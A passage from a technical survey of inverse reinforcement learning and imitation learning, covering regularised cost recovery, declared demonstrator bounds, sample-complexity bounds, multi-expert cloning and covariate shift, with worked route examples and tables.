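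According to the survey, GAIL also cannot handle demonstrations that mix several distinct styles. Occupancies alone cannot separate the styles, just as they could not separate the coin-tosser from the mixed policy. InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL, gives the policy an extra input that selects a style.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study adversarial imitation with one regulariser on the reward and another on the policy, as in GAIL. Their theorem allows general function approximation in a process with a fixed number of steps, so it also covers problems with too many states to list. They prove that, with K episodes of practice and N demonstrations, the regularised imitation gap is at most of order 1/K + 1/N. Shani and colleagues' per-episode bound shrinks only as 1/√K and 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much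 for the new bound.

The two rates measure different things, however. With the quadratic regulariser in the table above, the regularised gap is half the squared Euclidean distance between the apprentice's occupancy measure and the expert's, so a distance of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.005. If the regularised gap falls as 1/N, the distance falls as 1/√N. Zhou and colleagues also hold the regularisation parameters fixed, so more data brings the apprentice closer to the optimum of the regularised problem, which may not be the policy with the smallest worst-case gap.

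## Using a prior guess at the cost when the expert is imperfect

When the designer has no list of basis costs, too many cost functions explain the same demonstrations. The constant costs mentioned earlier make every policy optimal, and so do other trivial costs that are harder to spot. For any choice of state values u(s), setting the cost of each pair so that its slack σ(s, a) is zero gives every policy the same expected cost, ⟨ν_0, u⟩. In the route example, one such cost function assigns 0.3 to waiting, 0.2 to either route and 0.4 to each step in the final state. Waiting for ever and leaving at once then both have an expected cost of 0.3, even though the lower cost of the routes seems to favour leaving.

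*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how a strongly convex regulariser on the learner's policy stops constant rewards from explaining the expert's behaviour. Junca and Leiva regularise the cost instead. The designer supplies a rough guess ĉ at the cost of every state-action pair, and their method looks for a cost that stays near ĉ and fits the demonstrations.

### Inverse optimisation

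Inverse optimisation starts from an observed solution and finds an objective that makes it optimal. Many objectives usually do, so it also needs a criterion for choosing among them.

Here the observed solution is the expert's occupancy measure, and the ordinary problem is the linear program for a known cost. The candidates are the costs in C for which the expert is optimal. If any exist, they are the costs in the dual solutions, as shown earlier. Junca and Leiva choose the candidate c that minimises ‖c − ĉ‖², the squared Euclidean distance from the guess ĉ.

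For the traveller who always takes the short route, the candidate weights on time range from 2/3 to 1. A guess of 0.8 is in this range, so it stays at 0.8. A guess of 0.5 moves to 2/3, where the two routes cost the same. When a guess contradicts the demonstrations, the nearest candidate typically lies on the edge of the set, where some other policy is as good as the expert's.

The coin-tosser is not optimal for any average of time and risk, so there is no candidate to choose. Inverse optimisation meets the same difficulty outside decision processes. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, in *Inverse Optimization*, note that large sets of observed decisions make exact optimality hard to satisfy, and that the usual response is to penalise violations of the optimality conditions. Junca and Leiva do this too. With a weight κ ≥ 0 on the guess, they

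minimise κ‖c − ĉ‖² + ⟨μ_E, σ⟩ over c in C and u, subject to σ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The second term is the expert's total slack. If κ = 0 and C contains the weighted averages of the basis costs, this problem is the dual of the apprenticeship program with its sign reversed. A larger κ keeps the cost closer to the guess and allows the expert more slack.

### What the regularised solution looks like

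Replacing the slack constraints with penalties gives a min-max problem:

min over (c, u) of max over μ of κ‖c − ĉ‖² + ⟨μ_E − μ, σ⟩.

Junca and Leiva take C to be all costs between −1 and 1, so the designer needs no basis costs. They prove that the apprentice policy is optimal for the learned cost c_A and that u is its optimal value function. That alone does not pick out c_A, because every cost has an optimal policy and a value function. The missing condition comes from minimising over c. When μ satisfies the flow constraints, u drops out of the objective, and setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

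c_A(s, a) = ĉ(s, a) + (μ_A(s, a) − μ_E(s, a)) / (2κ),

clipped to lie between −1 and 1. The learned cost is above the guess where the apprentice goes more often than the expert, and below it where the expert goes more often. If no clipping occurs, substituting this back shows that the apprentice minimises

⟨μ, ĉ⟩ + ‖μ − μ_E‖² / (4κ),

its expected cost under the guess plus a penalty for departing from the expert.

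Suppose the designer of the route example knows only that waiting is bad, and guesses a cost of 1 for waiting and 0 for everything else. The expert is the coin-tosser.

| Weight κ | Wait | Short route | Long route | Final state | Learned costs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.27, 0.18, 0.18, 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.27, 0.18, 0.18, 0.36 |
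| 1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83, 0.04, 0.04, 0.08 |

When κ is close to 0, the apprentice copies the expert, including the waiting, as it always does with the class of all bounded costs. Any improvement has to come from the guess. The learned cost in the first two rows is also trivial. It is the cost from the start of this section, scaled down slightly, and a planner given only this cost could return any policy. The learned cost gives a reason not to wait only once the guess outweighs the demonstrations, which happens here at κ = 0.23.

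Junca and Leiva say that their problem has no solution at κ = 0 if the slack must be zero and the expert is suboptimal. This is true for a small class of costs, such as the averages of time and risk, but false for the class of all bounded costs, because that class contains the zero cost.

### How much a bad guess can cost

The learned cost minimises the objective against the apprentice's own occupancy measure, so the true cost cannot give a lower value. Writing V for the optimal value, which is never negative, we get

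ρ_true(π_A) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + κ‖c_true − ĉ‖² − V.

An apprentice with a perfect guess therefore does at least as well as the expert. With an imperfect guess, its possible loss grows with κ and with the squared error of the guess, summed over all pairs.

If the traveller in the example cares only about risk, the guess that waiting is bad has a squared error of 2. With κ = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.13 and the actual loss is 0.04. With κ = 1, the bound is 1.70, too loose to be useful, and the actual loss is 0.08. Other guesses can do more harm. If the designer guesses that only the short route is bad and sets κ = 1, the apprentice stops taking the short route and waits more than the expert did. A traveller who cares only about time then has a cost of 0.58 instead of 0.33.

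### The algorithm and its convergence bound

To solve the min-max problem, Junca and Leiva adapt a stochastic mirror descent method that Jin and Sidford developed in 2020 for ordinary decision processes. The method requires a simulator of the transitions and random draws from the expert's occupancy measure. As in Kamoutsi and colleagues' algorithm, each round updates the occupancies, the values and the cost from a few random draws. The main difference is the cost update, which lowers the cost of a state-action pair drawn from the expert's occupancy measure, raises the cost of one drawn from the apprentice's current μ, and moves the cost of a uniformly drawn one towards the guess, keeping all costs between −1 and 1.

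At the end it averages c, u and μ over all rounds. Accuracy means the duality gap, the total amount that the two sides could still gain by changing their own variables. To bring its expected value below ε, the theorem asks for a number of rounds of the order of the larger of

κ²|S|³|A|²/ε² and |S||A| log(|S||A|)/ε².

The first expression is larger than necessary, since the paper's lemmas give |S|²|A|². With that factor, doubling the side of a grid multiplies the number of rounds by 16 instead of 64. Either way, the guess makes the problem slower to solve, because the first expression is zero when κ = 0.

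Another result shows that the expected value of the regularised objective at the learned cost is at most ε above its optimal value. This bound measures the quality of the learned cost, since it compares the expert with the policy from the exact solution, not with the one the algorithm returns.

### The gridworld experiments

Junca and Leiva tested the method on a grid where obstacles cost 1, goal cells cost −1 and all other cells cost 0. Wind disturbs a fifth of the moves, and the discount factor is 0.7. To make a suboptimal expert, they stopped a linear-programming solver before it reached the optimum and used its occupancy measure at that point. The guess gave the true cost for a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and 0 everywhere else. They ran the algorithm 20 times from random starting points, for 100,000 rounds each, and averaged the results.

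They discuss weights of 0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.1. These are not as small as they look, because a single state-action pair on a grid has a very small occupancy. By the formula above, an occupancy difference of 0.01 changes the learned cost by 1 when κ = 0.005, but by only 0.05 when κ = 0.1.

As κ rose, the learned cost was close to zero in more of the empty cells, and the main obstacles stood out more clearly. When κ was too large, the learned cost did not reflect obstacles that the guess had left out and the demonstrations rarely touched. With weights of 0.001 and 0.005, the policy closely resembled the one learned without a guess. Junca and Leiva consider this a success because the cost became more accurate while the policy still followed the demonstrations. But the expert was suboptimal, so the policy had room to improve, and it gained little from the more accurate cost because it hardly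 changed.

It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the demonstrations. The guess was already right about every empty cell and half of the rest, so pulling the cost towards it would make the recovered cost more accurate even if the expert had shown nothing useful. At κ = 0, the zero cost is itself an optimal solution, and the nonzero cost the algorithm finds depends on where it starts.

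In a smaller test on a 6 by 6 grid, stronger regularisation made the duality gap shrink more slowly, as the theorem suggests. However, the theorem does not cover these runs, because they used a step size of 0.01 for μ, while the theorem prescribes about 0.0000025 on that grid for ε = 0.1.

### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

The method of Kim and colleagues, introduced earlier, uses a different kind of outside knowledge. The designer supplies an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. None of the demonstrators has to be optimal, and the bounds only have to hold for the rewards the designer hopes to recover.

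Two bad demonstrators can be enough to identify the best route. Suppose a traveller in the route example gives time and risk equal weight, so the long route is best. One demonstrator always waits, with a true shortfall of 0.375, and another always takes the short route, with a true shortfall of 0.125. If the designer declares exactly these numbers as bounds, the first demonstrator rules out every weight on time above 1/2 and the second rules out every weight below it. Only the true cost remains, although neither demonstrator took the long route. Looser bounds of 0.45 and 0.2 leave the weights on time from 0.4 to 0.6, and the long route is still best for all of them.

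False bounds can exclude the true weight without any warning. If the designer declares bounds of 0.05 for the short-route traveller and 0.5 for the one who waits, the remaining weights range from 0.6 to 0.67. The true weight is outside this range, but the set is not empty, so nothing reveals the mistake.

Kim and colleagues work with a much larger class than this, all nonnegative rewards that sum to 1 over the state-action pairs. They prove several things about the set that remains:

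- **Shrinkage.** A new demonstrator never enlarges the set. It removes something exactly when its declared bound is below its largest shortfall over the rewards still in the set. This is certain if the bound is less than the share of time it spends on pairs new to the data, divided by the number of pairs already seen. With 100 pairs seen and 20% of the time spent elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.002.
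- **Recovery from good demonstrators.** Take any mixture of the demonstrators. Under every remaining reward, the truly optimal policy falls short by at most the L1 distance from its occupancy measure to the mixture's, plus the mixture's average declared bound.
- **Recovery from coverage.** The optimal policy's shortfall is at most η under every remaining reward if, for each reward that would make it larger, some demonstrator with a nearly exact bound exposes the error.

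The last result is surprising because it holds even when every demonstrator is poor. For example, if we test the wrong weight of 0.8 on time, the waiting traveller's shortfall is the sum of three parts: the long route's own shortfall of 0.1, the waiting traveller's shortfall of 0.375 under the true weight, and 0.225 because the wrong weight widens the difference between waiting and the long route. The total of 0.7 is far above the declared 0.375, which rules out the weight of 0.8.

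### Specialists on a grid and in a language model

The standard alternative for demonstrators of mixed quality is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that better actions are more probable and fits the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a nearly perfect one under this method. In their own method, a bad demonstrator with a loose bound rules out very few candidate rewards.

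They compared the two on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
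| Increasingly skilled | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Combining the specialists' knowledge works almost as well as having an optimal demonstrator, even though the designer used a crude bound of 0.1 for everyone, regardless of skill.

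Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five artificial demonstrators that could each use only one of five tools. The model scored the correct answer higher than one that used a wrong tool in 64% of cases when trained on one demonstrator, and in 75% when trained on all five. Training with maximum entropy instead gave an average of 32%, which is worse than chance. This version of the method replaces the linear constraints with penalties, so the recovery theorems do not apply to it directly.

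### Choosing one reward from the set

A planner needs a single reward, and the recovery theorems leave a set of them. They guarantee that the optimal policy does well under every reward in the set, but other policies may do equally well. The set also contains the constant reward, however many demonstrators the designer adds.

Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy known to be worse. They also suggest requiring a positive slack on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited, which discourages untested behaviour. This can backfire when all the demonstrators perform poorly. In the example with exact bounds, requiring any positive slack on the long route leaves no feasible cost function, because the best action is the one nobody demonstrated.

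Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, plan with the centroid of a bounded part of the set of rewards that explain the expert. They give a formula for the centroid and estimate it from recorded demonstrations alone. Their method needs no prior guess at the cost, but it assumes that the centroid is representative, which can't be verified from the demonstrations.

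A designer who has both a guess and believable bounds could also combine the two methods by choosing the cost nearest to the guess among those that satisfy every bound. The constraints are linear and the distance is quadratic, so standard solvers can find this cost. In the example with the looser bounds, a guess of 0.9 for the weight on time would move to 0.6, which would change the traveller's route from the short one to the long one.

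## How many demonstrations are needed

The linear program uses only k numbers about the expert, namely the expert's expected cost under each of the k basis costs. The designer estimates these numbers from recorded trajectories. If every estimate is within η of the truth, the guarantee loosens by at most 2η, as shown earlier. The remaining question is how many trajectories are needed to make η small.

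### Averages over recorded trajectories

Suppose the designer records m independent trajectories. (Without a subscript, m is a number of trajectories, not a cost.) For a basis cost c_i, each trajectory gives one number, its normalised discounted cost

(1 − γ) · [ c_i(s_0, a_0) + γ c_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² c_i(s_2, a_2) + … ],

which lies between −1 and 1 and whose expected value is the expert's cost under c_i. The estimate is the average of these m numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value. For numbers between −1 and 1, it gives

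Pr(the estimate is off by η or more) ≤ 2 exp(−mη²/2).

All k estimates must be accurate at once. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2k exp(−mη²/2). Setting this equal to δ′, the failure probability the designer will accept, and solving for m gives m = 2 ln(2k/δ′)/η². To loosen the guarantee by at most ε, we need η = ε/2, so m = 8 ln(2k/δ′)/ε².

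The algorithm of Kamoutsi and colleagues also draws random samples from a simulator, and these can mislead it too. If each source of error gets half of a total failure probability δ, then δ′ = δ/2 and

m = 8 ln(4k/δ)/ε².

With 10 basis costs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5,350 trajectories. Halving ε quadruples this number. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. With ε still at 0.1, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the number only to about 8,500.

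Recorded trajectories are also finite. Cutting each one off after H steps discards costs with a total weight of γ^H, so it adds at most γ^H to each error. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 530 steps bring this bound below 0.005.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs, so the formula can greatly overestimate how many trajectories are needed. For the coin-tossing expert in the route example, it gives about 4,100 trajectories, while a direct calculation with a normal approximation gives about 35 for the same ε and δ. The second number is smaller because the costs of single runs vary much less than the range from −1 to 1 allows, and because only an overestimate of risk does much harm to the apprentice.

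### Why the number of states does not appear, and when it returns

The formula contains k but not the number of states. The apprentice doesn't have to learn what the expert does in each state, because the transition probabilities (or a simulator) and the basis costs already determine the cost of each of its own policies. It needs the demonstrations only to set the benchmark for those costs. The number of trajectories grows only logarithmically with k, so going from 10 basis costs to 1,000 raises it from 5,350 to about 9,000.

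When the class contains all costs between −1 and 1, the number of trajectories needed again depends on the number of states. The worst cost in this class assigns either −1 or 1 to each state-action pair, so there are 2^(|S||A|) candidates, and all of them need good estimates. Setting k = 2^(|S||A|) in the formula replaces ln k with |S||A| ln 2. For 1,000 state-action pairs, the formula gives about 558,000 trajectories.

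With a fixed basis cost, overestimates of some occupancies tend to cancel underestimates of others. An adversary that chooses the sign of the cost separately for each state-action pair can make all these errors add up.

Matching the expert's distribution of returns in total variation (half the L1 distance) is a stricter goal and can require exponentially many demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli construct problems with S states and H steps in which (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 trajectories are too few. With 11 states and 7 steps, this is 999,999 trajectories, and every algorithm has an expected error of at least 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it knows the dynamics and the reward. They therefore compare return distributions by the Wasserstein distance instead.

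### Copying the expert's actions

Unlike the linear program, behaviour cloning uses the recorded actions. If the expert is deterministic, a learner can repeat the expert's action in every state it has seen and act arbitrarily elsewhere. If we again assume that each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, the expected cost of the last state-action pair is the normalised cost.

Let p be the probability that one of the expert's runs visits a particular state. The probability that m recorded runs all miss this state and a new run visits it is p(1 − p)^m, which is at most 1/(em) for any p. Summing this bound over the states shows that a new run visits an unseen state with probability at most |S|/(em). Until that happens, the learner and the expert behave identically, and afterwards their costs can differ by at most 2. The learner's expected gap is therefore at most 2|S|/(em), so m =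 2|S|/(eε) runs are enough for an expected gap of at most ε.

| Method | States | Trajectories for ε = 0.1 | Trajectories for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating ten basis costs | Any number | 5,350 | 535,000 |
| Copying | 100 | 740 | 7,400 |
| Copying | 1,000 | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| Copying | 65,536 | 482,000 | 4,820,000 |

The comparison is rough because the rows for copying bound the average gap, while the bound in the first row holds with 95% confidence. It still shows that copying needs more demonstrations as the number of states grows, but only ten times as many for ten times the precision. Copying also works for every bounded cost.

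When there are too many states to list, the learner fits a policy from some class, such as a neural network, and can act wrongly even in familiar states. Older analyses predicted that its errors would compound over long runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave a more favourable answer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it as follows. Suppose the class contains the expert's policy and is not too large, and the learner picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. Then D², the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories, falls as 1/m. (This distance sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two probabilities.) The cost gap is at most of order

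√(V · D²) + B · D²,

leaving out logarithms. B is the range of a run's total cost, and V measures how strongly the expert's own random choices affect its cost. A deterministic expert has V = 0, so the gap falls as 1/m. For an expert that randomises between actions with different consequences, the bound falls only as 1/√m. The coin-tosser is an example, because the learner has to estimate the bias of the coin.

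This result covers whole runs, so errors cannot compound further. But it depends on the policy class containing a good approximation to the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in continuous control, the errors of a broad family of cloning methods can grow exponentially with the length of the run. An apprentice that knows the dynamics and whose cost class contains the true cost avoids this, because it only needs accurate cost averages.

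### What it costs to ignore the actions

The number of trajectories needed to estimate the basis costs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for copying a deterministic expert. A better analysis can't close this gap. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) prove in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a learner that sees only the cost features, not the actions, needs on the order of 1/ε² expert samples, with ε measured in normalised cost. This is true even if the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic and optimal.

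Their proof uses two states, X and Y, and a start in either with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, every action in Y moves to X with probability 0.111. In X, one special action moves to Y with probability 0.101, say, and all the others do so with probability 0.111. There are two possible worlds:

- In the first, X is the good state, and the expert always takes the special action. It spends 51.5% of its discounted time in X.
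- In the second, Y is the good state, and the expert always takes an ordinary action. It spends 50% of its time in each state.

The learner sees a list of states and must decide which of the two worlds it is in. This is the same as deciding whether a coin lands heads 51.5% or 50% of the time, and it takes about 11,000 observations to be right with 95% confidence in either world. If the bad state has a cost of 1 and the good state a cost of 0, a wrong decision adds only 0.015 to the cost. Halving the difference between the worlds halves this loss but quadruples the number of observations needed. If the learner could see the actions, a single visit to X would be enough to identify the world.

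Moulin and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of expert samples has the matching order, 1/ε². It doesn't require the dynamics to be known, but it has to interact with the environment. If the expert's actions are hidden and the dynamics are unknown, this interaction is necessary even with unlimited demonstrations, because they may show which state the expert favours without showing how to reach it. An example is learning to drive from a video that shows the car but not the driver's hands.

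### Mimic-MD: using the dynamics where the recordings run out

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents Mimic-MD, a method that combines the recorded actions with the dynamics. It is for a deterministic expert in a process with H steps and known transition probabilities. The expert may act differently at each step, so "state" here means a state at a particular step.

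1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. In every state that the first half visits, fix the expert's recorded action.
3. Call a run "off the map" from the moment it reaches a state that the first half never visits.
4. Use the second half to estimate how often the expert is off the map at each state-action pair.
5. Choose the actions in the unvisited states so that the apprentice's off-the-map occupancies are as close as possible to these estimates in L1 distance.

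While a run stays on the map, the apprentice and the expert take the same actions, so their occupancies there are equal. The apprentice can compute these occupancies from the transition probabilities without sampling error. It has to estimate only what happens off the map, where few runs go.

To write step 5 as a linear program, we can add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 when the run leaves the map and never switches back. The variables are occupancies of state, flag and action, with the usual flow constraints. In visited states, the program sets the occupancy of every action except the recorded one to zero. It minimises the sum of absolute differences from the estimates over the pairs with flag 1, using extra variables to turn the absolute values into linear inequalities. The resulting policy does not need the flag, because the action in a visited state is fixed and the flag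 in an unvisited state is always 1.

Like the other methods that match occupancies, Mimic-MD needs no list of basis costs but can't improve on the expert.

Copying alone has an expected loss of order |S|H²/m in total cost, because a run reaches a state missing from the demonstrations with probability of order |S|H/m, and each such event can affect up to H steps. Mimic-MD, which also uses the known dynamics, reduces the loss to order |S|H^(3/2)/m. It estimates occupancies only for the runs that reach missing states. Because these runs are rare, the L1 error of the estimates is only of order √(|S| · (|S|H/m)/m) = |S|√H/m at each step, and the errors add up over H steps. Knowing the dynamics thus improves the rate by a factor of √H, which is 10 for runs of 100 steps but small for short runs.

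### Rewarding randomness: a faster rate for a different quantity

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a problem that looks for a cost and a policy together. In terms of costs, it is to

minimise over c in C: (average recorded cost under c) − min over π of [expected cost of π under c − β · entropy of π].

The costs are totals over H steps, and β is the weight on the causal entropy term described earlier. With β = 0 and weighted averages of basis costs, this is the dual program with its sign reversed. With β > 0, the only optimal policy for each cost is

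π_c(a | s) = exp((V(s) − Q(s, a))/β),

where V(s) is the lowest regularised cost from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same after first taking action a. An action's probability falls as its cost rises but never reaches zero.

The problem turns out to be closely related to maximum likelihood, the method behind behaviour cloning. Taking logarithms and using Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[V(s′)] gives

−β log π_c(a | s) = c(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)].

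If we add this up along a recorded trajectory, most of the values cancel, leaving the trajectory's cost, minus the lowest regularised cost, plus a "luck" term for the start and for each transition. Each luck term is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state actually reached. With a fixed start and deterministic transitions, these terms are zero, so maximum likelihood and the min-max problem choose the same cost on any set of demonstrations. With random transitions, the luck terms average out only over infinitely many demonstrations. On finite data, maximum likelihood over costs can therefore become a nonconvex problem, while the min-max problem stays convex.

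For costs that are linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If no cost in the class reproduces the expert exactly, the divergence instead falls to within a constant factor of the best the class can achieve. The squared error in the cost's weights also falls as 1/n, and they prove a lower bound showing that this is the best possible rate. The theorem requires that different weights produce different behaviour and that n exceed a threshold, but not that the expert visit every part of the state space.

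This doesn't make the cost gap fall as 1/n, and neither does Zhou and colleagues' 1/N rate for regularised imitation. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin once, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the learner estimates the coin's bias from 2,500 tosses. The estimate is typically off by 0.01, so the learner's cost differs from the expert's by the same amount. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.0002, because it depends on the square of the error.

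Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the point themselves in an appendix. If the true cost is in the class, they show that

cost gap ≤ β · (range of the entropy) + 2 · (largest error in the expert's estimated cost over the class).

The second term is the 2η from the start of this section, and it still falls as 1/√n. The bound on it depends mainly on the variance of the features, so it can be much tighter than Hoeffding's when the expert's runs resemble one another. The first term comes from the regulariser, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. With 10 steps, 4 actions and β = 0.1, it can be as large as 0.1 · 10 · ln 4 = 1.4 in total cost, or 0.14 per step. The designer can shrink β in proportion to 1/√n, but this raises the threshold for the fast rate, which contains a factor of 1/β. A designer who only wants a low worst-case gap can set β to zero, while one who wants to recover the cost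 weights has a good reason to keep β positive.

### Asking the expert for more

Besides learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, the learner may be able to ask what the expert would do in a state the learner has reached. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, Foster and colleagues' result removes much of the classical argument for asking. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that asking has a different benefit: the learner can succeed with a less expressive model.

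The OVI algorithm needs only a class of value functions that contains the expert's own. At each step of the process in turn, it runs the policy found so far, queries the expert's action in the states it reaches, and then solves a game between an adversary and the learner. The adversary picks the value function that gives the learner's actions the highest cost relative to the expert's, and the learner shifts probability towards actions with lower costs. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and with 1/ε⁴, or 1/ε² if the class is convex, but doesn't depend on the number of states.

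Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, where every learner that uses only recordings, without asking questions or knowing the dynamics, needs on the order of |S|/ε trajectories. On the same problems, OVI succeeds with one question about a state that the expert never visits.

They also tested a simplified version of OVI on four standard control tasks, using an expert network with two layers of 64 neurons. Behaviour cloning did well when the learner's network was as large as the expert's but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI still performed well with two neurons per layer.

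Another of their results is that a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can need on the order of |S|/ε rounds, even if it knows the true cost exactly and may question the expert. From the cost, the learner can tell which states are good at the second step, but not which first actions lead there. An apprentice that knew both the dynamics and the cost could compute an optimal policy with no demonstrations. This result is consistent with the ln k formula, where the small number of demonstrations relies on the apprentice having a model or a simulator.

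### Several experts with different goals

Designers often get more demonstrations by recording several people, who may not want the same thing. Suppose a fast route has a time cost of 0 and a risk cost of 1, a safe route has a time cost of 1 and a risk cost of 0, and a middle route has a cost of 0.1 for each. One expert always takes the fast route and another always takes the safe one. Both routes are Pareto optimal, but cloning the experts' pooled data gives a policy that takes each of the two half the time, so its average time and risk costs are both 0.5. The middle route is better by 0.4 on both.

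Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* that more data doesn't solve this problem. In their construction, another policy beats the pooled clone on every objective by a third of the reward's full range, even with infinitely many demonstrations. A one-sided apprentice would do better in the three-route example because it knows the basis costs. With the pooled data as its expert, it would take the middle route and reach α* = −0.4. However, its guarantee is relative to the average of the two experts, so the apprentice's time cost may be higher than the first expert's.

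Cloning each expert separately avoids the bad compromise but wastes data wherever the experts agree. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, MA-BC, finds the states in which the recorded experts chose different actions. For those states, it uses only the data of the expert it is copying, and for all the others it pools everyone's data. For deterministic, Pareto-optimal experts, the error for one expert is at most proportional to

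C · (number of states where all agree)/N + (number of other states)/N_ℓ,

where N_ℓ is the number of state-action pairs from that expert and N is the total from all of them. The factor C is the largest ratio, over the states where all agree, of this expert's occupancy to the pooled data's.

Suppose ten experts provide equal amounts of data, visit the 1,000 states equally often and disagree in 50 of them. Then C = 1, and the bound is proportional to (950/10 + 50)/N_ℓ = 145/N_ℓ, compared with 1,000/N_ℓ for separate cloning, so each expert needs to provide only about a seventh as much data. If one expert often visits states that the others never reach, C can rise to N/N_ℓ, which is 10 here, and this advantage disappears. A matching lower bound shows that no method that copies each expert from recordings alone can avoid this dependence on C.

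## When the recorded states are not those the expert would visit

The linear program uses only the expert's average basis costs, which are estimated from how often each state-action pair appears in the recordings. If the recordings show the right actions but in the wrong proportions, more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong averages.

Suppose the expert in the route example always takes the short route. It spends half its discounted time at the start, so its risk cost is 1/2. But the camera at the start often fails, and only 20% of the recorded pairs come from there. The recordings cover both states and show the correct action in each, yet the risk cost estimated from them is 0.2. No policy is both this safe and as fast as the expert, and the program's solution takes the long route with probability 0.4. If the true cost is time alone, the apprentice's cost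 is 0.1 instead of 0.

In this case the program's optimal value of 0.1 shows an error, because the true α* is at most 0. At least one estimate must be off by 0.1 or more. An optimum of zero or less would not show whether the recordings are reliable.

### How recordings become distorted

Statisticians call this problem covariate shift, meaning that the inputs in the data are distributed differently from those the learner will meet, while the right response to each input stays the same. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes. The expert may have started somewhere else. The data may consist of isolated state-action pairs, as when an engineer shows a driver photographs of junctions and asks what to do at each. An expert who wants to teach may also concentrate on the hardest situations.

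*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds some practical causes, such as a sensor that keeps breaking down in summer, or tasks so long that only short segments can feasibly be recorded.

Teaching can change the actions as well as the states. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to a partner made detours. They passed through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. These detours helped a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learn the rewards, but an apprentice that matches average costs would treat the time spent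 looping as something the expert wanted.

### Every state demonstrated, and still the wrong policy

Doko and colleagues construct a process with two states in which the program fails to find the expert's policy even though the demonstrations cover both states. Every run starts in the first state, where a slow action moves to the second state with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in the first, while a fast action always moves to the second. The second state is final and has one action. The expert always takes the slow action.

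With a discount factor of 1/2, let a, b and d be the occupancies of the slow action, the fast action and the second state. The flow constraint for the first state is

a + b = 1/2 + a/4,

where a/4 comes from staying put. Since the three occupancies sum to 1, b = 1/2 − 3a/4 and d = 1/2 − a/4. The expert has b = 0, so a = 2/3 and d = 1/3. (The formula printed in the paper would give a = 0 here, which is impossible because every run starts in the first state.)

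The designer receives one demonstration for each state, but no information about how often the expert visits it, and gives each state weight 1/2. Each state-action pair has its own basis cost, with either sign allowed, so the program minimises the largest absolute difference between the apprentice's occupancies and the recorded ones. The differences are |a − 1/2|, 1/2 − 3a/4 and a/4. Raising a lowers the second and raises the third, and the two are equal at a = 1/2.

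| | Slow action | Fast action | Second state | Largest difference from the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Recordings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Program's answer | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The apprentice takes the fast action with probability (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5, although the expert never does. It has to reach the second state sooner to match the recorded share, and only the fast action achieves that. Under the original one-sided class, the apprentice makes the same mistake with probability 1/9. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change either probability.

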